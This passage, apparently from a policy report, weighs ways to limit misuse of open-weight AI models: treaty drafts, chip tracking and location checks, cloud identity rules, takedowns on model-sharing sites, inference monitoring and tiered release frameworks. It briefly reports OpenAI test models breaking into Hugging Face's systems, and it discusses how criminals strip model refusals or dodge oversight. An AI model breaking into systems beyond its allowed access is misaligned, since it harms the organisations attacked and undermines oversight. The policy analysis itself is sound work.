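The risk has fallen by more than half. Most of what remains comes from the two outsiders, who would produce a 19% risk even if the other eight never published anything. To get the total below 10%, each of the ten developers would need to cut its own chance to about 1%.

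The assumption of independence ignores how real developers influence each other. If all ten rely on the same safety test and it misses a danger, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all of them publish or none does, and the chance of a release is only 10%. Competition can have the opposite effect, since a company may publish because no rival has yet. If exactly one of the ten always publishes, the chance of a release is 100%, even though each developer's own chance is still 10%.

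The calculation also covers only one model per developer. A 65% chance in each generation of models becomes about 96% over three generations. The 10% figure is invented, so these results aren't forecasts, but they show how reliable every developer would have to be.

### How a treaty reaches a private person

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids member states from making or using chemical weapons. It also requires each state to make the same acts a crime for anyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. The United States, for example, passed a law in 1998 to apply the convention to American companies and individuals.

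Japan had no such law in March 1995, when members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Japan had signed the convention but not ratified it, and the convention didn't take effect until 1997. Investigators had found traces of sarin near the group's compound months before the attack, but making it wasn't a crime in itself. A clear ban would have given them a reason to search the compound, though it might not have been enough, since the police were also wary of raiding a religious organisation. Japan's parliament banned sarin within weeks of the attack.

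In 2004 the UN Security Council applied the same idea to every country. Its Resolution 1540 requires all UN members, even those outside the weapons treaties, to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials.

On paper, a similar resolution on AI would cover states that refuse to sign a treaty. But any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it, and each government would still have to write and enforce its own law. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Wan (2025), who runs the programme on these weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that the existing weapons regimes are already faltering and their enforcement is weakening. If governments struggle to enforce rules on nerve agents, they will probably struggle more to enforce rules on AI model files.

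It also isn't obvious what such a law should forbid. Someone who uses an open model to help make a biological weapon is already committing a crime in most countries, but downloading the model is legal. A government could ban possession of particular weights, as most countries already do with child sexual abuse images. That ban surely deters some people, but offenders still trade the images in large numbers. A ban on owning a useful coding model would also have far less public support.

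### Uranium, encryption and weights

Inspectors can keep track of uranium because they can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. If someone takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, the facility's accounts no longer balance.

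If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was. In this respect, weights are like encryption software, which the US government controlled as a munition until 1996. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon, then dropped the case after three years. PGP's source code also came out as a book, because the export rules didn't cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition back into a computer.

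The encryption controls did have some effect. Large American software companies had something to lose by breaking them, so they obeyed, and for years sold foreign customers versions with deliberately weak encryption. But the controls failed to stop individuals, who could spread encryption software by copying a file.

Weights are much harder to produce than encryption software, though. A good programmer could write an encryption program at home, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre. (Weights also make a worse book. At 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3 would run to about a billion pages.)

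| Item | Can inspectors count it? | Can the holder copy it? | Who can make more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weight | No | States with enrichment plants |
| AI chips | Yes, but small clusters are easy to hide | No | A handful of companies |
| Encryption software | No | Yes | A good programmer |
| Published weights | No | Yes | A handful of developers with huge data centres |

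A treaty has its best chance of controlling model weights before they are published, while the developer still needs a large data centre that inspectors can visit, much as they visit uranium facilities. After publication, the weights are hard to contain for the same reason as the encryption software PGP, since anyone with a copy can make more.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

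The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much computing and gpt-oss-120b about five times. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code against a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that existed before the treaty, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP.

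To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, they would have to declare the location of every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to the treaty's technical body, or move the cluster to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be poorly suited to secretly training a large model.

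Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They aren't sure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find. Their limit of 16 chips therefore depends heavily on sales records, police work and informants.

The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some AI research. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, more than five times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. Without a research ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

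The draft gives states a good reason to join, because members could keep using their AI chips under supervision, while outsiders generally couldn't buy any from members. To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, the others could start with sanctions, move on to sabotage and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties didn't stop North Korea.

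The treaty's rules against cheating are weakest for the United States and China, the countries where they matter most. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist of only those two countries, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to also check on each other with their own intelligence agencies.

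Little would change for someone who already has an open model. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using already-released weights, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens would use only a five-hundredth of the draft's limit for existing models and a fiftieth of the amount at which anyone would need permission, and Jonas, the imaginary extortionist in Belgium, used even less.

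The limit on memory might do more to restrict private use, apparently by accident. Scher and colleagues included it to prevent secret training across many small sites. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560, so nobody could legally hold the full model in the memory of a private, undeclared cluster. People could still run it in a declared data centre, where inspectors would be looking for illegal training rather than reading the model's answers. They could also run a smaller model at home.

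The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, not crimes such as blackmail, so it would be unfair to call this gap a failure. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they judged that running existing models wasn't obviously dangerous enough to need controls. They warn that if developers build a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference too, with much more invasive measures. A treaty of this kind would therefore need to come into force before anyone publishes such a model.

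### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely less on treaties in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one of them dominate the rest. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so threats may not work on them. Governments should therefore try to limit what these actors can do, whatever they intend.

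Their main proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling them would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and relocation. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would supervise the disposal of old ones so that nobody could secretly resell them.

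Governments are a long way from doing this, and they control AI chips less strictly than enriched uranium. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

The argument for controlling chips is also weaker for open models than for closed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the amount of computing used for a model and its test scores, and conclude that restricting chips would substantially limit rogue actors. But someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs only enough chips to run it, not to train it. Chip controls might stop a terrorist group from training its own frontier model, but hardly any group could afford to anyway.

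Their other two measures work only while a model stays closed. Governments would help protect the weights of the most advanced models against theft. AI companies would watch for malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce known pathogens. If a model is dangerous enough to need protection from thieves, it makes little sense to let the developer publish it. The strategy therefore implies some limit on open releases. That limit would probably do more to keep capable AI from terrorists than tracking every chip.

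*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA to oversee both the training and use of AI, with limits on computing that the agency could lower as methods improve. Such limits make sense for enormous systems, but a single attacker doesn't need much computing. Any limit low enough to catch an attack like those in AISI's tests would also catch a great many ordinary programmers.

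### If criminals ignore the rules

A treaty won't deter someone who is already planning to blackmail a hospital, which is a good reason not to rely on bans on using or possessing open models. It's a much weaker reason to oppose rules for developers, because a criminal can't download a model that nobody has published or spend $500 million training one.

Aum Shinrikyo's history supports the case for controlling suppliers. The group had money and trained scientists, and it wanted both nuclear and chemical weapons. It bought the ingredients for sarin through companies it controlled, but it never obtained the enriched uranium it needed for a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare. They are probably right about nuclear weapons, but it's harder to tell with the other two because most terrorists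 have preferred guns and bombs anyway.

Rules for suppliers are easiest to enforce when there are few suppliers. The leading open models come from a handful of companies, nearly all of them in China or the United States, so two governments could cut off most of the supply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, they might gain a couple of years.

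Over time, more companies would be able to supply such models. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed to a third each year, and a dollar keeps buying 49% more computing each year, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $5.6 million in three years. Thousands of companies could afford that. A simple promise by two governments to stop their companies publishing dangerous weights would be far easier to negotiate than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but it would lose its effect much sooner.

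A treaty that took effect on 1 December 2026 would have come too late to stop criminals from using Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack small company networks, though it could have kept models with greater hacking ability out of their reach for a while. A treaty could do more in biology, where models have so far given novices little measurable help with laboratory work.

A ban on publication would also make closed weights more attractive to steal. A criminal gang has little reason to break into Anthropic or OpenAI when a free model only a few months behind will do. If the free models stopped improving, the reward for stealing a closed one would grow every year, and a single thief could publish the weights.

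### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have mostly agreed to keep talking. In September 2026 the US announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

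The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both sides keep the agreement, it doesn't limit what their companies may publish, because it concerns their armed forces. The incident channel is more relevant to open weights. If someone used a Chinese open model to attack an American power company, the two governments would at least have a way to discuss whether China was behind it.

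The two governments may find it easiest to go further on biology, because neither would gain from an epidemic started by a private group. Pacific Forum, an American foreign policy institute, argued in a 2026 brief that both countries would benefit from cooperating on the biological risks of open-source AI. Scher and colleagues list joint US-Chinese standards for open weights and weapons risks among the steps governments could take immediately. China's commerce ministry has already named "non-state actors" as a reason for its draft export controls, so the two sides wouldn't have to start by arguing over whether the problem exists.

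The United Nations is still defining the problem. Its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, started a project on it in August 2025. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the risks as underexplored. Policy debates tend to reduce them to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons, although language models spread differently from drones and may need different rules. UNIDIR planned to examine malicious uses of open models, then assess whether existing arms-control and export rules could be adapted. It also planned to look for gaps in national law enforcement and jurisdiction, which matter most when an attacker acts alone.

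Lopez Conte (2026) finds in the UNIDIR article *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy still hasn't kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors. Yet Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI was on the agendas of many intergovernmental forums in 2025, both inside and outside the UN.

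A treaty could leave a gap partly because governments discuss civilian and military AI separately. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, conclude that companies can't manage these risks by regulating themselves, and that governments need to coordinate on minimum standards. But the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on technology, left out military uses of AI. The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the international summits on military AI have concentrated on systems developed for armed forces. A civilian model that a private person downloads and uses as a weapon doesn't clearly belong in either the civilian or the military discussions.

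## Can cloud companies, chip makers and model-sharing sites close the gap?

These companies can narrow the gap, mostly when malicious actors depend on someone else's computers. A cloud company can check who rents its chips, and an inference provider can also see what its customers ask a model to do. Chip makers can help less, because the control they are closest to offering shows where a chip is but not what it's running. A model-sharing site can delete a dangerous model, which makes it harder to find. None of these companies can do much about someone who already has the weights and a good enough computer.

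| Company | What it can see | What it can do | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | Refuse, report or cut off a customer | People with their own hardware, a foreign provider or a false identity |
| Chip maker | Roughly where a chip is, if the chip supports it | Help the government detect smuggling | Anyone using a chip where it's supposed to be |
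| Model-sharing site | The files people upload | Delete a model or restrict access to it | Anyone who finds a copy elsewhere |
| Inference provider | Requests and answers | Block requests and ban customers | Anyone who runs the model themselves |

### The American proposal of January 2024

Jonas, the imaginary extortionist in Belgium, rented two chips from an American cloud company. A know-your-customer rule would have required the company to verify his identity, as a bank does when someone opens an account.

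The US government has tried to require identity checks for people who rent computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cites a January 2021 executive order that told the department to propose these checks. The order was a response to foreign hackers misusing American cloud services.

The department published its proposal three years later. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers' identities, and the department could have barred particular foreigners, or people in particular countries, from renting. The companies would also have had to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being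 aware of a high probability, so a company couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not finding out.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become a binding rule. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from the 2021 order, which Trump signed, but they seem to have stalled too.

If the proposed rule had been in force, Jonas would have had to prove his identity. An American with the same plan would have faced much less scrutiny, because the rule targeted foreign customers.

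### What a cloud company can see

A company that rents out bare machines knows the name and payment details the customer gave, which may be false, and the IP addresses the customer connects from. It can also measure how busy the chips are and how much data goes in and out, which is often enough to guess whether the customer is training a model or running one. A customer who rents sixteen H200s and immediately downloads 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face is probably about to run Kimi K3. But the company would see much the same activity whether the customer was a hospital or an extortion gang.

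To tell them apart, the company would have to read the customer's data, and it may not be able to. Some data-centre chips can keep a customer's work encrypted even while processing it, a technique called confidential computing. *The Open Weight Paradox* lists this among the technologies that could make open models safer, since it can protect sensitive data and weights, but the encryption would protect a criminal's work equally well.

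Identity checks are more useful after a crime. The rental records probably wouldn't lead the police to suspect Jonas, but if they already suspected him, the records could help them build a case. The name on the account can also be wrong. For example, the intruder who ran AI on an organisation's hijacked cloud account would have passed any identity check the victim had passed.

### New rules on renting chips

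Recent American rules on cloud computing are aimed at China rather than at criminals. For years, the US Commerce Department didn't treat renting out chips as an export, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

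Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres and exporters must also investigate their customers, including who owns them.

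Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule covers overseas data centres, but Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that Chinese companies can still use Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes buyers of some chips sold to China responsible for keeping unauthorised people from using them remotely. American officials would presumably have trouble checking how carefully a Chinese data centre does this.

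Congress is considering further measures. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets remote use of restricted technology, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports could be more useful against criminals than a threshold, because a small customer can still act suspiciously, but the company would have to notice the suspicious behavior.

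These rules may do more to limit the misuse of open models indirectly. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and if they can't rent enough chips abroad, their next models may come out later or be less capable. That would affect everyone who hopes to misuse those models, including people who never rent chips.

### Thresholds that miss small customers

Running or altering a finished model takes far less computing than these rules are designed to detect. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for reporting foreign customers at 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H200s, enough to run Kimi K3, would take about 500 years to do that much computation. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens takes about one 500,000th of the threshold. The reporting requirement also applied only to training, so a customer who simply ran a published model would never have triggered it.

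The November rule has a lower threshold, but it would miss the same people. Sixteen H200s are about 2% of the limit, and the 320 needed to retrain all of Kimi K3 are 42%. Jonas could rent a whole data centre without reaching the limit, because the rule counts only computing supplied to companies from particular countries.

A threshold low enough to catch that fine-tuning job would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Anyone who ran two H100s continuously for three days would exceed it, and that includes many students and start-ups. The threshold would still miss most people who remove a model's refusals.

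Even the 2024 proposal, with its very high threshold for reporting, worried the industry. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, warned cloud companies that the identity checks could be burdensome. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include companies that help deliver web pages or look up website addresses.

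Reporting small customers would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 customers a year rent at least sixteen chips and ten of them are planning a crime. If a screening system flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else, it will flag nine criminals and about 1,000 innocent customers. Somebody would have to investigate all of them, probably by looking at private data. These numbers are invented, but any search for a few criminals among many ordinary customers has this problem.

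Checking customers' identities without reporting what they do with the chips would be a better compromise. A cloud company could verify everyone who rents more than a handful of advanced chips, keep the records for a limited time and hand them over only if a court orders it to. This would rarely prevent an attack, but it would make renting chips under a false name harder.

### Checking where a chip is

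American lawmakers also want chip makers to help find smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented it as a way to stop China from obtaining American chips illegally.

The committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 8 December, the House had added the bill to its annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

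The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow regular inspections of the place where the chips are supposed to be, or certificates from an American company that controls them. Another option is a location check, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

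At least in public, chip makers disagree with the bill's supporters about whether chip tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Foster has an interest in making his bill sound practical. Still, timing a chip's reply is simple, and the harder problem is probably confirming that the right chip sent it.

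Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the bill. It asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which could give a dishonest owner time to move chips, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the text of the bill supports both points.

But even a perfect location check would do little to stop a lone attacker like Jonas, whose rented chips were where they were supposed to be. The bill also covers only exported chips, and the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

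### Controlling what a chip does

Some researchers want to build chips that can enforce rules about their use. Under one proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a chip could produce a signed record of a training run for an inspector to check, or limit how much computation it does without approval. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues for controls of this kind over restrictions on open weights, because people could keep downloading models while the hardware enforced the rules.

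This is a long way off. The proposal lists unsolved problems with older hardware, with checking signed records from huge numbers of chips, and with civil liberties. It would also need broad international support, since a buyer who wanted unrestricted chips could look for a manufacturer that left out the controls.

Even if the hardware worked, somebody would have to decide what to forbid. A limit on unapproved computing could catch secret training of a large model, but it would have the same trouble with small jobs as the cloud thresholds do. A chip could check a model's weights against a list of banned ones, but altered weights wouldn't match. To judge whether a request was criminal, the chip or a program attached to it would have to read the user's work, and many law-abiding people would refuse to buy a computer that did that.

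The chips already sold are a more immediate problem. A manufacturer might add a location check to some of them through a software update, but it can't add a new secure component, and an owner who wants to hide where the chips are could decline the update. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to run around 250 copies of Kimi K3.

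Old chips eventually wear out or become too expensive to run. Until then, better methods let them run more capable models, so an uncontrolled chip may become more useful to an attacker.

### Deleting models from sharing sites

Model-sharing sites have a simpler task, because they can look at what people upload. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If an automatic safety test cost $1 per model, testing all of them would cost $2 million, which a large site could probably afford. (The real cost would vary enormously with the size of the model.)

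Deciding what to delete is harder. A model made to produce child abuse images is an easy case, but a general model that doesn't refuse requests is usually legal and has plenty of innocent users. Hugging Face seems to tolerate most such models, judging by the number that Tech Against Terrorism found advertised there.

Casper and colleagues cite some evidence from earlier research that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive forum. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and a copy remained available on another site. Anyone determined to get the model still could, but people casually browsing Hugging Face would no longer have come across it.

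Nobody seems to have measured how many would-be users give up when a site removes a model. That number probably depends on how well connected they are to other users. Members of dark web forums already share models adapted to make abuse images, so deleting models from a mainstream site would do little to stop them. A teenager acting on impulse is much less likely to know where to find such a forum.

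A site could also keep a model available but ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. That might deter some misuse, and the site would know who to contact if someone found a serious flaw. But one approved user could pass the file to everyone else.

### Inference providers

Inference providers are best placed to notice misuse because requests and answers pass through their machines. Like the developer of a closed model, they can filter both and look for patterns across a customer's account. If a provider offers Kimi K3 with good monitoring, the model is nearly as well protected on that service as a closed model would be.

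Many companies can offer the same open model, so a customer banned by one can go to another, and a provider with strict checks may lose honest customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. A legal duty to monitor would reduce the pressure to loosen checks among companies in the same country. But a provider in a country without such a duty could still sell access to a large model with its refusals removed to customers who couldn't run one themselves.

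Monitoring would also take away one of the main reasons for choosing an open model. A law firm or clinic may use one because the provider promises not to keep its data. As a compromise, a program could check each request and keep only the suspicious ones for a person to review. Another option would be to require closer checks only for models with their refusals removed, and for customers who use them heavily.

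Criminals use services that could catch them, as the hackers behind PROMPTSTEAL and the sellers of Xanthorox did. Google could shut down some of Xanthorox's accounts because it controlled Gemini, and an inference provider running an open model has the same control over its own service.

### How much are partial checks worth?

A check that a skilled attacker can avoid may still be worthwhile, because many attackers aren't skilled. A novice is more likely to pay for a hosted model than to set one up on sixteen rented chips. If providers checked identities and watched for misuse, the novice would have to risk being noticed, find a less careful provider or settle for a model that runs at home. The best models that fit on a gaming computer lag behind the frontier, so the novice would lose some capability by moving to private hardware.

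This benefit would shrink as small models improved. Once a model with a given ability can run on a gaming computer, people no longer need to rent chips to use it, so identity checks on rentals can delay private use of the most capable models but probably not prevent it.

Partial checks may also move activity to places that are harder to monitor. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users to foreign providers, smuggled hardware and private computers. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey suggests that employees often ignore inconvenient rules, but using a banned chatbot to write an email isn't much like committing a crime that could lead to prison.

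The dark web forums that forbid cloud services are a closer comparison, because their members have turned to open models on their own computers for fear of being traced. Making images this way costs little, but an extortion gang that wanted to use Kimi K3 would have to give up a cheap hosted service, then buy a large amount of scarce memory or rent chips from a company that might ask for identification. The gang could probably manage this, but many novices working alone couldn't.

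## Would limiting open releases make people safer?

A limit on open releases would probably make people safer if it covered only the most dangerous models and if Chinese developers observed it too. An American limit alone would achieve little at the moment, because the best open models are Chinese. Limits can also hurt people who rely on open models for work that closed models can't or won't do. Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026, when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems and commercial models blocked its attempts to investigate.

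Hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban all open models. The disagreement is mainly about what to do with the most capable ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent critic of releasing such models openly, calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

### What people gain from open models

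Some research is impossible without the weights. Scientists can't study how a model works internally through an API, for example. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can also attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, which is a more realistic test than sending requests to a company's service.

Privacy is another reason to use open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building and the model still works if the internet connection fails. People can also adapt open models to languages or professions too small to interest a large developer.

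Open models make the market more competitive, because several companies can host the same model and undercut each other. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against restrictions, argues that businesses can then use cheap specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for difficult problems.

The benefits of open AI models are hard to quantify. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. But that figure covers ordinary software, and they acknowledge that there are few studies of open AI models. Nobody has measured either the total benefits of these models or the total harm from their misuse.

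The argument about power became more concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after a letter from the US government. A foreign company that had built its products on those models lost access to them overnight. A developer can't switch off a model that others have downloaded, which worries people who want limits on open releases but gives a hospital in Brazil, for example, a good reason to choose an open model.

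Most governments can't train a leading model, so they can either download one or depend on a foreign company's service. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites research that found only 39 countries host large public cloud facilities, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs.

Many of these benefits don't require a dangerous model. A clinic that wants summaries of patient records doesn't need a model that can break into company networks, so a limit only on models above some danger threshold could leave the clinic unaffected. But hacking ability depends heavily on general programming skill. A threshold set for hacking would probably also restrict the best open coding models, which are among those businesses most want.

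### The case for a danger threshold

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should lean towards waiting, because it can't undo publication. Holding back a harmless model for six months deprives people of six months of use, whereas publishing a dangerous one exposes everyone to it permanently.

This is a strong argument for careful testing before release, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop waiting. Some doubt will always remain, so a rule that any doubt justifies waiting would keep every capable model closed forever.

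In 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, at least about the models of the time, but it is little evidence about much more capable ones. Investigators also rarely find out what someone ran on a private computer, so some misuse may go undetected.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool was built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

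If those reports are right, an open developer's model helped someone break into large, presumably well-defended companies. The committee's account doesn't make clear whether the attacker ran the model privately or paid for access to it. If the attacker paid, the company providing access could have noticed the misuse and cut it off, and the case would be weaker evidence against open weights.

Without a shared threshold, each developer also decides for itself what is too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if R1 was at least as dangerous as Opus 4,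 Anthropic's caution would have protected nobody, because people could have used R1 instead.

### Proposals for graded release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose releasing models in tiers. Most could stay open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be useful to science, the developer would verify identities and let only qualified researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights.

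Checking downloaders is the weakest part of the proposal. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Unlike a leaked medical database, which harms the patients in it, a leaked model gives a new ability to everyone who gets a copy. The controlled environment is much safer because the weights stay inside it, but it is also much closer to a closed model.

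Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, and conclude that the safest course may be to keep most of the world from using them. On this point, their position is hard to distinguish from wanting the strongest models closed.

The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is more interesting politically, because one of its two authors is a leading Chinese publisher of open models. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to consider four factors:

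- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who will be watching;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from a criminal to a badly adapted copy of the model;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once a well-resourced attacker has altered it;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one.

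The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, perhaps through an API while testing continues. The developer should suspend the release of a red model.

Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Many open developers take less care. Still, the House committee reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking at the time, and that anyone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The staged release gave the security partners a head start but did not limit who could eventually get the weights.

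The framework doesn't make clear whether that decision was wrong. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgement rather than pass a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer that needs to publish to win customers has an incentive to judge its model optimistically.

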